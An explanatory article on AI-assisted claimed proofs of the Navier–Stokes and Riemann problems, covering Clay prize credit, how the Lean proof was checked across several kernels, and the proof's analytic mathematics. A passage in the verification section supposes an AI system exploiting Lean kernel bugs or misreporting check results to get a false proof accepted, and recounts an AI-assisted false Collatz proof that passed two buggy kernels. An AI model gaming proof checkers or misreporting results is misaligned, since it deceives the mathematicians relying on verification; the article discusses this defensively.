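**OpenAI** has the earliest proof of statements C and D. The complaint about a loophole has little support in the rules. For most of the Millennium problems, the institute can treat a counterexample as a special case, keep the main prize for a reformulated problem and pay the finder a small award from other funds. This doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, because the institute accepts a resolution of them in either direction. The institute could still decide that a forced example does not satisfactorily answer the questions in the official description, but that would be hard to defend because the description includes C and D.

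The greater difficulty is finding someone to give the prize to, because OpenAI's paper names no individual authors. The company credits "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers", but according to Daily Baltic, the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts in the subject.

**Alpöge and Buckmaster** are named people whose theorem also satisfies the official wording. They would need to publish a proper paper and let others check the profile. The institute does not consider supplementary material that authors send it, so they should give the journal's referees access to the profile and the interval program. They too relied heavily on AI, and Faisal reports that their paper acknowledges using Claude throughout. If the institute counts OpenAI's proof as the solution, it would have to decide whether a later, stronger theorem also deserves a prize, and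 it has no rule about that.

It would be harder to give them a share of a prize for OpenAI's proof. The special attention to earlier work applies to published insights, and their papers on the forced equations came out on 7 September, two days after OpenAI's agents had finished. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered during the talks to say publicly that he and Alpöge deserved the Clay prize, if it could release its result after theirs.

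**Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa** published their work on forced blow-up well before September. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, theHigherGeometer quoted the rule on earlier insights and imagined the prize going to them, since it could not go to AI. The European Mathematical Society wrote in *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and pointed to references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's paper.

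In the Navier–Stokes paper, however, those three references are a regularity theorem, Leonhard Euler's original work on fluids and Fefferman's description of the problem. The society may have had OpenAI's Euler paper in mind, which does cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Their work is indirectly connected to the Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI gave its agents the Euler proof before they solved Navier–Stokes. But the Navier–Stokes proof uses a different mechanism, and OpenAI cites earlier work by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi for the idea of using oscillations to transport momentum. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a good claim to a place in the citation, but it is less clear that OpenAI's proof "depends crucially" on their insights, and the unforced November proof seems to depend on them even less.

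In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as "apparently" settled and left evaluation and credit to its rules. As of 23 November, it listed both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as "Active".

### Who could win the Riemann prize?

The Riemann proof raises no question of interpretation, because it proves the hypothesis as the institute stated it. The generalized version is more than the prize requires. But there is no paper, only an archive of Lean code on a personal website. That is not a refereed publication, so the two-year waiting period has not begun.

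In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted that the proof had been "found and formally verified" and called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. It still expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The 2018 rules require general acceptance and do not use the word "understanding", but the institute explains that broad acceptance comes from understanding. It concedes that computers and formal verification were far less developed when it wrote the rules, but maintains that the principles are still valid. The update does not mention Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof.

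According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the mathematics channel Numberphile that the institute would not pay out until mathematicians had extracted enough knowledge that people can understand. He also said the institute had not decided who should get the credit.

Alpöge is the obvious candidate because he is the only human author, and no existing rule disqualifies him for using Claude. The institute would have to judge how much of the solution is his. It may also have to choose between him and whoever first publishes a readable proof. If other mathematicians find a much shorter argument in the Lean code and a journal prints theirs first, their paper could become the solution under consideration. The institute could then include Alpöge in the award because his release would count as earlier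 work. Masullo's separate manuscript, written without AI, might also qualify if he completes it and it is correct.

As of 6 December, 凤凰网 reported, Alpöge had not said whether he would seek the prize.

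## How was the Riemann proof checked?

To show that Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is not enough that the code compiles. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, came out eight days before Alpöge's release and lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

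1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard was referring to 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October. About 45% of them came with Lean code. In around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did.

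On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that Alpöge's proof met all four conditions and that they had "full confidence" in it. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, endorsed the statement. Two number theorists published the fullest records of the tests. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks Sutherland ran at MIT and includes the logs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks from the University of Waterloo.

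### Is the statement right?

Buzzard uses a version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. In this version, a^n + b^n is never equal to c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Alpöge's theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which Sutherland reproduces in full. It takes a complex number s, makes three assumptions about it and draws one conclusion. In order, its parts read as follows:

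- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `riemannZeta s = 0` means that s is a zero of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. As n runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, this excludes −2, −4, −6 and the other trivial zeros. Here it matters that Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Otherwise −2 would remain, and the statement would be false.
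- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the true zeta function has no value.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is 1/2. For natural numbers, Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0. The real part of s is a real number, so here Lean uses the ordinary fraction.

The definition also depends on what `riemannZeta` means. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the sum of 1/n^s wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties away from 1, so a reader can trust `riemannZeta` without studying its construction. Loeffler and Stoll also used the library's L-functions to derive Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would be hard to do with faulty definitions.

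Robin's inequality offers a way round the zeta function altogether. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let γ be Euler's constant, about 0.577. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that RH is true exactly when

σ(n) < e^γ n log log n

for every n above 5,040. When n is 10,080, for example, the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,878. Volunteers joined Alpöge's proof to an existing Lean proof that RH implies the inequality, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anyone who accepts Robin's theorem can therefore get RH from a formal statement about divisors and logarithms.

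Other famous theorems are much harder to state in Lean. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Alpöge's main file contains five theorems, one for RH and four for versions of GRH. Rubinstein's record prints all five and explains why they match what mathematicians mean by RH and by GRH for Dirichlet L-functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that there was no written proof to mistranslate, so the question Hansen raised about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whether the Lean proof matches the written one, does not arise here.

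### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it turns the author's commands into complete proofs and passes each one to the kernel. The Riemann archive has 175,187 files, which Lean calls modules. According to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), the whole build takes 21 hours on a powerful rented Amazon server. The modules can compile in parallel, so the time depends heavily on the machine.

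Size alone can prevent outsiders from checking a proof. Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Universities compiled the Riemann proof on their own computers. Sutherland's build finished without errors at 16:43 UTC on 20 November, the day of the release, and Rubinstein's had finished by the next day. In their joint statement, the Lean community reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and all obtained the same proof file. Maier notes that one module compiles slightly differently between builds, but that this does not change the proof.

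Compiling unknown code is also risky, because Lean files can run programs on the computer that compiles them. Malicious code could delete files or tamper with the results. Volunteers therefore repeated the build inside a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same proof file.

That file is a plain list of every definition and proof step that the theorems need, with no commands to run. It is 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland put a 7.7-gigabyte compressed copy online. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can check the file without building the archive.

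### Does the code prove that statement?

A theorem in Lean can have the right name and the wrong content. The following lines compile even when Mathlib is present:

```lean
namespace Hidden
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis :=
  True.intro
end Hidden
```

Inside `Hidden`, the name `RiemannHypothesis` refers to a trivial statement instead of Mathlib's. This is easy to spot in three lines, but a redefinition could be anywhere in 17 million lines and might affect only a single symbol.

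To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a short challenge file. It imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Lean's Comparator tool then compares the challenge with the submitted proof. The statements and all the definitions they use must be identical, down to Lean's basic definitions of numbers and equality.

Alpöge's theorems passed this comparison in two separate programs, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche. Sutherland's copy of the challenge exactly matched the one in a public repository. He also compared all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in his build with the official ones, byte by byte, and found no difference, which rules out an altered definition in the library itself.

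For each of the five theorems, the command `#print axioms` lists only Lean's three standard axioms. So no proof depends on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or on an axiom added by Alpöge and Claude. The theorem statements contain no extra assumptions either, unlike the Lean theorem in the November Navier–Stokes release, which assumes a numerical profile.

### Is the proof valid?

Lean's kernel had already checked every proof during the build. Sutherland then had it recheck all the compiled modules using leanchecker, a program that leaves out most of the rest of Lean. The kernel accepted all 175,187, and Rubinstein got the same result.

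Sutherland had also run three independent kernels successfully by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

| Kernel | What it checked | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | Each module | Accepted all, finishing at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, written in Rust by Chris Bailey | The exported proof file | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche, written in Lean by Joachim Breitner and Claude | The exported proof file | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
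| lean4lean, written in Lean by Mario Carneiro | Each module | Accepted all, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit |
| Lean's own | The exported proof file | Still running |

Rubinstein's own run of nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) without an error. According to Jay, volunteers also ran two other kernels, one written in C# and one in Java, and both accepted the proof.

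Some tools failed at first, but none found a mistake in the proof. The five modules that lean4lean did not accept at first contain long calculations that exceeded its default limit on the number of steps. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that come with Lean 4.36 stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they could not handle one of its definitions, a reflexive inductive type. An example of such a type is a tree in which a single node can have infinitely many branches. A newer version of con-leche supports these types. The version of lean4lean that comes with Lean 4.36 could not read the files because Alpöge's proof uses the older Lean 4.33.1.

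Lean's own kernel was slow on the exported file because it uses only one thread. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, which is about 37 hours of computing if all the threads were busy throughout, so a single-threaded program of similar speed would need about a day and a half. Maier reported that on the morning of 22 November, neither the Lean kernel nor the last stages of Comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, had produced a result.

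The previous day's joint statement had already listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Perhaps someone else's run had finished, or the statement referred to the module-by-module check. This matters little because the same kernel had by then accepted every module, and other kernels had accepted the whole file.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

The volunteers used so many kernels because AI models had recently become very good at finding bugs in them. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if one starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd, one always reaches 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof, although it was wrong.

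*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to how Lean's kernel handles types defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree in which each branch point holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into simpler ones, and in certain cases the translation dropped part of the original before the kernel had checked it. A nonsensical expression in that part could lead to a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues posted a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

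Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against the practice of checking a proof with a second kernel. Lawrence Paulson helped create Isabelle, another program for checking proofs. Isabelle doesn't need to store complete proofs, because only a small protected part of it can create a theorem. Lean stores them, partly so that other programs can check them, and this takes a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a false proof that the first had accepted, and nanoda had missed this one too.

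De Moura answered that nanoda had failed for a different reason. It did examine the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had a separate bug, which its developers had since fixed. The false proof worked only because it exploited both bugs. This is a good reply in the Collatz case, provided that people keep their kernels up to date. But the case also shows that using two kernels is less safe than one might hope when an AI model can search for weaknesses in both.

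Paulson's argument leaves out another advantage of storing a proof as large as Alpöge's. Without the exported file, anyone who wanted to check the theorem would have had to run the author's code.

### A kernel with a proof of its own

Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, wanted a checker that could not accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he writes that he started at the end of July, while on leave before the birth of his first child. He first had a program justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This worked for a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

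Con-leche avoids that drawback, because a single proof covers every run of the program. The proof relies on an interpretation of Lean in set theory, in which each type becomes a set and each expression of that type becomes an element of the set. A true proposition becomes a set with one element, and a false proposition becomes the empty set. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts fits this interpretation. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of a false proposition, because that proof would have to be an element of the empty set.

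De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The program can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The guarantee is limited because Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Benjamin Werner's earlier translation of a logic close to Lean's into ordinary set theory with some additional very large infinite sets. If that theory were inconsistent, far more than the Riemann proof would be in doubt.

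There is also some circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A correct program can still give a wrong answer if the compiler that turns it into machine code has a bug. To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would then have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed. By 22 November con-ron had also accepted the Riemann proof.

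### The shorter proof of 25 November

Volunteers also tried to shrink the archive. Deleting everything the five theorems do not use would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the volunteers never got the reduced version to compile. They found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the archive. Most of the rest builds up the mathematics that the argument needs, much of which Mathlib lacked.

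On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof that he had made with colleagues and Claude. It is a thorough rewriting of the original. The repository, lsernau's *grh-lean*, has two editions:

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 15 million (17 million with blank lines and the like) | About 300,000 | About 76,000 |
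| Files | About 175,000 | About 800 | About 790 |
| Time to build | 21 hours on a powerful server | | One to two hours on an ordinary computer, with Mathlib already compiled |

The compact edition is about 200 times shorter than the original. By comparison, Hales reports that pruning cut a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from 500,000 lines to 200,000.

Sernau did not give full details of the method. He said he expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed it up again. Expanding the definitions exposes repetition between parts of the proof from different files. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the human researchers gave directions and suggestions. Jay quotes a commenter who had been attempting the same thing with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, and who said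 he had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Anthropic's version appeared.

The five theorems are the same as before, so the tests were too. Rubinstein compiled all 794 modules of the compact edition, found only the three standard axioms and had Lean's kernel go through every module again. He then ran Comparator in its strictest mode, which compares the statements and uses six kernels:

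- Lean's official kernel
- a version of it that stops if the computer's memory becomes corrupted
- nanoda
- lean4lean
- con-leche
- con-ron

All six accepted the proof within five hours. Rubinstein ran this test without a sandbox because his university's computers do not allow one, but Sutherland got the same result using a sandbox on two machines.

The shorter proof passed the complete test, which the original had not finished by 22 November. Sernau and his colleagues started from Alpöge's code, so the shorter proof is not an independent discovery. But if the original was accepted only because of an undetected bug, whatever exploited that bug would have had to survive a rewrite that removed more than 99% of the text.

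### What doubts remain?

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a bug that affected Lean 4.33.1, the version that Alpöge used. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a tiny fake proof of Fermat's theorem as correct. The bug was outside the kernel and could mislead someone who relied on the check marks on the screen. The tests of the Riemann proof relied instead on the kernel's results for every module and on the results of separate programs that checked the exported file.

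Claude was involved in almost everything. It helped to find the proof, it wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI system trying to get a false proof accepted could in principle have exploited a bug or misreported a result. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. More importantly, nobody has to trust Claude, because Bailey's nanoda predates the proof, the logs and scripts are public, and dozens of people have repeated the build.

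Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". That is reasonable, because the result could now be false only if specialists missed an error in a one-line definition they read closely, or if half a dozen kernels all have bugs that let the same false proof through.

None of these programs can show why the theorem is true, because a kernel does not pick out the few steps that contain the idea. The original code has almost no comments. Sernau's readable edition includes a guide for readers, but when it came out, no mathematician had read the whole new proof and there was no accompanying paper.

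The first attempts to explain the proof came within days. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with three AI systems, but thirteen of the guide's hypotheses were still unproved. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components. Naskręcki's project also extracted one of the central deductions, that the Riemann hypothesis follows if certain sums over primes never rise too far above their expected size, and had two kernels check it separately.

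## How does a bound on a sum over primes give the Riemann hypothesis?

The arithmetic half of Alpöge's proof shows that certain sums over primes stay close to or below their expected size on some very long stretches of numbers. The analytic half shows that this would be impossible if the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2. Most of the analytic half uses classical tools, some more than a century old.

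### The centred prime sum

The von Mangoldt function Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Thus Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) are all log 2, about 0.693, while Λ(6) is 0. The function comes from Euler's product for ζ(s). Taking the logarithm of the product and differentiating it gives

−ζ′(s)/ζ(s) = Λ(1)/1^s + Λ(2)/2^s + Λ(3)/3^s + …

when the real part of s is greater than 1. On the left, ζ(s) is in the denominator, so each zero of the zeta function becomes a pole, a point where the fraction is infinite. On the right are the primes and their powers.

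The centred prime sum is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs over the whole numbers up to y and γ is Euler's constant. The weight y/n − 1 shrinks to zero as n approaches y, so the sum doesn't jump when y passes a prime. The other terms subtract the sum's main term, y log y − (1 + γ)y. When y is a million, the main term is about 12.2 million. If RH is true, G(y) can then be no larger than about 48.

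### From primes to zeros

Contour integration turns G into a sum over zeros. It starts from the formula

(1/2πi) ∫ u^s/(s(s − 1)) ds = u − 1 if u is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise,

where s moves up a vertical line to the right of 1. Put u = y/n, multiply by Λ(n) and add up over all n. Numbers n above y contribute nothing, so the result is

Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) = (1/2πi) ∫ (−ζ′(s)/ζ(s)) · y^s/(s(s − 1)) ds.

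We then move the vertical line to the left. Each time it crosses a pole, the sum gains a term called the residue. If a function behaves like r/(s − a) near a, its residue there is r. The factor 1/(s(s − 1)) shrinks fast enough at great heights that the ends of the line make no difference. The integral tends to zero as the line moves far to the left, which leaves only the residues.

| Pole | Cause | Residue |
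|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | The pole of ζ, together with the factor 1/(s − 1) | y log y − (1 + γ)y |
| s = 0 | The factor 1/s | log 2π |
| s = ρ | A non-trivial zero ρ | −y^ρ/(ρ(ρ − 1)) |
| s = −2k | A trivial zero | −y^(−2k)/(2k(2k + 1)) |

The pole at 1 is a double one, so its residue takes a little more work. Near s = 1,

- −ζ′(s)/ζ(s) is 1/(s − 1) − γ + …
- y^s is y(1 + (s − 1) log y + …)
- 1/s is 1 − (s − 1) + …

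Multiplying these together with the remaining factor 1/(s − 1) gives y/(s − 1)² + y(log y − 1 − γ)/(s − 1) + …, and the residue is the numerator of the second term. This is exactly the main term that G subtracts. What is left is an explicit formula:

G(y) = log 2π − Σ y^ρ/(ρ(ρ − 1)) − (a negligible term from the trivial zeros),

where ρ runs over the non-trivial zeros. As in Riemann's formula for π(x), each zero ρ = b + it contributes a wave. Here its height is proportional to y^b, and it oscillates as log y increases. Zeros come in pairs at heights t and −t, and the imaginary parts of their waves cancel.

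If RH is true, b is always 1/2 and ρ(ρ − 1) is −(1/4 + t²), which is −|ρ|². Each wave then has height √y/|ρ|². The sum of 1/|ρ|² over all the zeros is 2 + γ − log 4π, about 0.046. So apart from the negligible term, RH forces

(G(y) − log 2π)/√y

to stay between −0.046 and 0.046. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* plots this quantity and the band around it for y from 10 to 10 million.

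### The case y = 10

One can check the formula by hand for y = 10, where only seven numbers contribute.

| n | Λ(n) | 10/n − 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6931 | 4 | 2.7726 |
| 3 | 1.0986 | 2.3333 | 2.5634 |
| 4 | 0.6931 | 1.5 | 1.0397 |
| 5 | 1.6094 | 1 | 1.6094 |
| 7 | 1.9459 | 0.4286 | 0.8340 |
| 8 | 0.6931 | 0.25 | 0.1733 |
| 9 | 1.0986 | 0.1111 | 0.1221 |
| Total | | | 9.1145 |

Since 10 log 10 is 23.0259 and 10(1 + γ) is 15.7722, G(10) is 9.1145 − 23.0259 + 15.7722, or about 1.861. Subtracting log 2π, which is 1.838, and dividing by √10 gives about 0.0072, well inside the band.

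Summing over the zeros gives the same value. The five lowest pairs, at heights from 14.13 to 32.94, contribute about 0.0075, the trivial zeros subtract 0.0005, and all the other zeros together add the remaining 0.0002.

Calculations like this could never have proved RH. Any zero off the line would have to lie beyond the first 1.5 billion zeros, at a height t above 500 million, and its wave would have a coefficient of only about 1/t². Even with real part 0.6, a pair of such zeros would not produce a wave as tall as the whole band until y was around 10^158.

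### Why an upper bound is enough

A bound of the form |G(y)| ≤ Cy^θ, with C constant, would rule out any zero with real part greater than θ, because the wave from such a zero would outgrow the bound. But the arithmetic half of the proof bounds G only from above, which seems to allow large negative values.

This can't happen with waves, because they average to zero. Suppose a quantity averages zero over a long stretch and never rises above 0.01. Its positive part averages at most 0.01, and its negative part must balance that, so the average absolute value of the quantity is at most 0.02. It can have deep troughs, but they must be rare. In the same way, a bound on the crests of the waves in G also limits their troughs.

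Edmund Landau found a way to make such arguments rigorous early in the twentieth century. It uses the Mellin transform of G,

Ĝ(s) = ∫ G(y) y^(−s−1) dy,

where y runs from 1 to infinity. A wave y^ρ has the transform 1/(s − ρ), so every wave in G becomes a pole of Ĝ. Working out the integral gives

Ĝ(s) = −ζ′(s)/(ζ(s)s(s − 1)) − 1/(s − 1)² + (1 + γ)/(s − 1).

The last two terms cancel the pole at s = 1. The only poles left to the right of 0 are at the non-trivial zeros.

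Now suppose that G(y) is at most Cy^θ, where θ lies between 1/2 and 1. If this holds for all large y, it holds for every y from 1 onwards once C is large enough. Let

H(y) = Cy^θ − G(y),

which is never negative. Its transform is Ĥ(s) = C/(s − θ) − Ĝ(s).

The integral for Ĥ(s) converges when s is a large real number. As s moves left along the real axis, the integral may stop converging at some point b. Landau's theorem states that Ĥ must then have a singularity at b itself. To see why, expand Ĥ as a power series around a real number a slightly to the right of b:

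Ĥ(s) = Σ (a − s)^k · (1/k!) ∫ H(y)(log y)^k y^(−a−1) dy.

If Ĥ had no singularity at b, this series would still converge a little to the left of b. When s is real and less than a, every term is positive or zero because H is, so we can swap the sum and the integral to get back ∫ H(y) y^(−s−1) dy. This integral would then converge to the left of b, which contradicts the choice of b.

The zeta function has no zeros at real numbers s between 0 and 1, because (1 − 2^(1−s))ζ(s) equals 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − … there. The terms of this series alternate in sign and shrink in size, so its sum is positive. Ĥ therefore has no singularity on the real axis to the right of θ, and its integral converges at every real s greater than θ.

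The integral must also converge at every complex s with real part greater than θ, because the size of y^(−s−1) depends only on the real part of s. So Ĥ has no poles there, and the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than θ. If the bound holds for every θ above 1/2, with a constant C that may depend on θ, then the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2.

Other one-sided statements about primes are equivalent to RH for the same reason. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) uses Landau's theorem to show that RH is true exactly when

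∫ (π(t) − Li(t)) dt/t,

taken from 2 to x, is negative for all large x, with Li also measured from 2. Landau himself worked on a conjecture that Pafnuty Chebyshev made in 1853. Chebyshev gave each prime p the weight e^(−xp) and expected the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 to outweigh those that leave remainder 1 as x tends to 0. As Neroli (2026), in *On the Fujii conjectures*, recounts, Landau, and Hardy and Littlewood, showed that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for the L-function of the character with N = 4. Alpöge's proof covers that function, so Chebyshev was right.

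### Zeros on the real axis

Because of the sign of G, an upper bound works even for the Dirichlet L-functions for which mathematicians had not been able to exclude a real zero close to 1. Landau's argument therefore doesn't require excluding such a zero first, even though a real zero puts a singularity on the real axis.

For a character χ, the centred prime sum uses χ(n)Λ(n) instead of Λ(n) and has a different main term. A real zero β still contributes −y^β/(β(β − 1)), which is positive because β − 1 is negative. This contribution does not oscillate, because β has no imaginary part. If β were 0.9, it would be about 11 times y^0.9.

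If β were the first singularity in Landau's argument, Ĥ(s) would then tend to minus infinity as s approached β from the right. This is impossible, because Ĥ(s) is the integral of a function that is never negative. A lower bound on G would not rule out such a zero, because the zero increases G.

### Bounds that hold only on windows

The arithmetic half, which uses long chains of theta lifts, gives less than Landau's argument needs. As *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes it, for every small positive ε there is a positive combination G_P of centred prime sums that satisfies

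G_P(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

at every point x of certain windows from Y to Y^(3/2). If Y is 10,000, the window ends at a million. There are windows as far out as one likes, but between them G_P may exceed the bound, so H is no longer positive everywhere.

The remedy is to differentiate the transform many times. Apart from its sign, the k-th derivative of Ĝ at s is

∫ G(y)(log y)^k y^(−s−1) dy.

The new factor (log y)^k moves the weight of the integral out to large y. As a simplified example, suppose a zero has real part 0.8 and height t, and we take the derivative at s = 2 + it. The integral then weights the zero's wave by u^k e^(−1.2u), where u = log y. This weight peaks at u = k/1.2, and the peak becomes narrower relative to its position as k increases.

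On the same logarithmic scale, the window runs from log Y to 1.5 log Y. If k is chosen so that the peak is at about 1.2 log Y, about 5% of the weight lies outside the window for the 100th derivative. For the 1,000th derivative, where Y is roughly 10^300, only about a hundred-millionth lies outside. The peak fits because the end of the window is a power of Y. A window from Y to 2Y would cover a smaller and smaller part of the logarithmic scale as Y increased, and the peak would not fit inside it.

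Taking high derivatives also increases the nearest pole's contribution relative to the others. A pole with residue r at distance d contributes k! · r/d^(k+1) to the k-th derivative, up to a factor of absolute value 1. The zero at 0.8 + it is at distance 1.2 from 2 + it.

If G(y) is at most y^0.7 throughout the window, then H is not negative there, and the window contributes at least as much to the k-th derivative of Ĥ at the real number 2 as at 2 + it. But Ĥ has no singularity within 1.2 of the number 2. The term y^0.7 causes one at 0.7, which is 1.3 away, and the zeros of the zeta function are all more than 14 away.

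The zero's effect at 2 + it should therefore exceed anything at 2 by a factor that grows like (1.3/1.2)^(k+1). This factor is about 3,200 for the 100th derivative and a 35-digit number for the 1,000th. For large enough k, it outweighs every fixed constant in the calculation, including a very small residue, and the part outside the window becomes negligible, so the zero cannot exist.

(This version assumes that no other zero lies much further to the right, since the wave of such a zero could be large outside the window. To ensure this, one starts with a zero close to the right-hand edge of the region that contains them all.)

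### Keeping the zero visible in a combination

The argument could also fail because the bound applies to a combination of sums. If two L-functions had the same zero and entered the combination with opposite signs, their waves might cancel. The upper bound would then give no information about that zero.

In Alpöge's proof, the transform of G_P has residue −S(ρ)/(ρ(ρ − 1)) at the zero ρ. For the zeta function's sum alone, S(ρ) would be the multiplicity of ρ. Because S(ρ) is positive, the transform has a pole at ρ, and the pole has the right sign for an upper bound to exclude it.

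Holtz (2026) gives a shorter version of the analytic half in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, and the same danger arises there. She sums over inert primes, the primes that remain prime in a chosen quadratic number field. In the field made with the square root of −1, these are 3, 7, 11 and the other primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. If χ is the character for N = 4, the weight (1 − χ(p))/2 is 1 for these primes and 0 for 5, 13 and 17. Because of the minus sign, a zero shared by ζ(s) and L(s, χ) can cancel out. Holtz uses a quadratic large sieve, an inequality about many quadratic characters at once, to find a twist of the sum in which the supposed zero does not cancel.

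She also replaces the windows with an average over the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. It may seem surprising that such a sparse sample is enough. But at y = j^4, a wave y^ρ becomes j^(4ρ), and the corresponding sum over j is

Σ j^(4ρ − 4s − 1) = ζ(1 + 4s − 4ρ).

The zeta function is infinite only at 1, so this function's only pole is at s = ρ, where the integral over all y also has a pole. Holtz shows that the sampling preserves every pole with real part greater than 1/2, but she does not derive the arithmetic bound.

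Rubinstein's guide also deduces RH from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. The deduction needs two further estimates for Dirichlet characters, which the guide proves for suitably chosen auxiliary primes using published theorems.

### Choosing θ and ε

The bound x^(1/2 + 9ε) is never quite as good as √x, and the combination G_P may change when ε does. The proof can still exclude every zero to the right of the line because it makes its choices in the following order:

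1. Suppose there is a zero ρ with real part b greater than 1/2.
2. Choose θ between 1/2 and b.
3. Choose ε so small that 1/2 + 9ε is less than θ.
4. Take the combination and the windows that the arithmetic half supplies for this ε.

If b is 0.8, taking θ = 0.7 and ε = 0.02 gives a bound of x^0.68. The gap between 0.68 and 0.7 leaves room for constants and other minor losses, because x^0.02 eventually exceeds any constant. A zero with real part 0.51 would need a finer choice, such as θ = 0.505 and ε = 0.0005, for a bound of x^0.5045.

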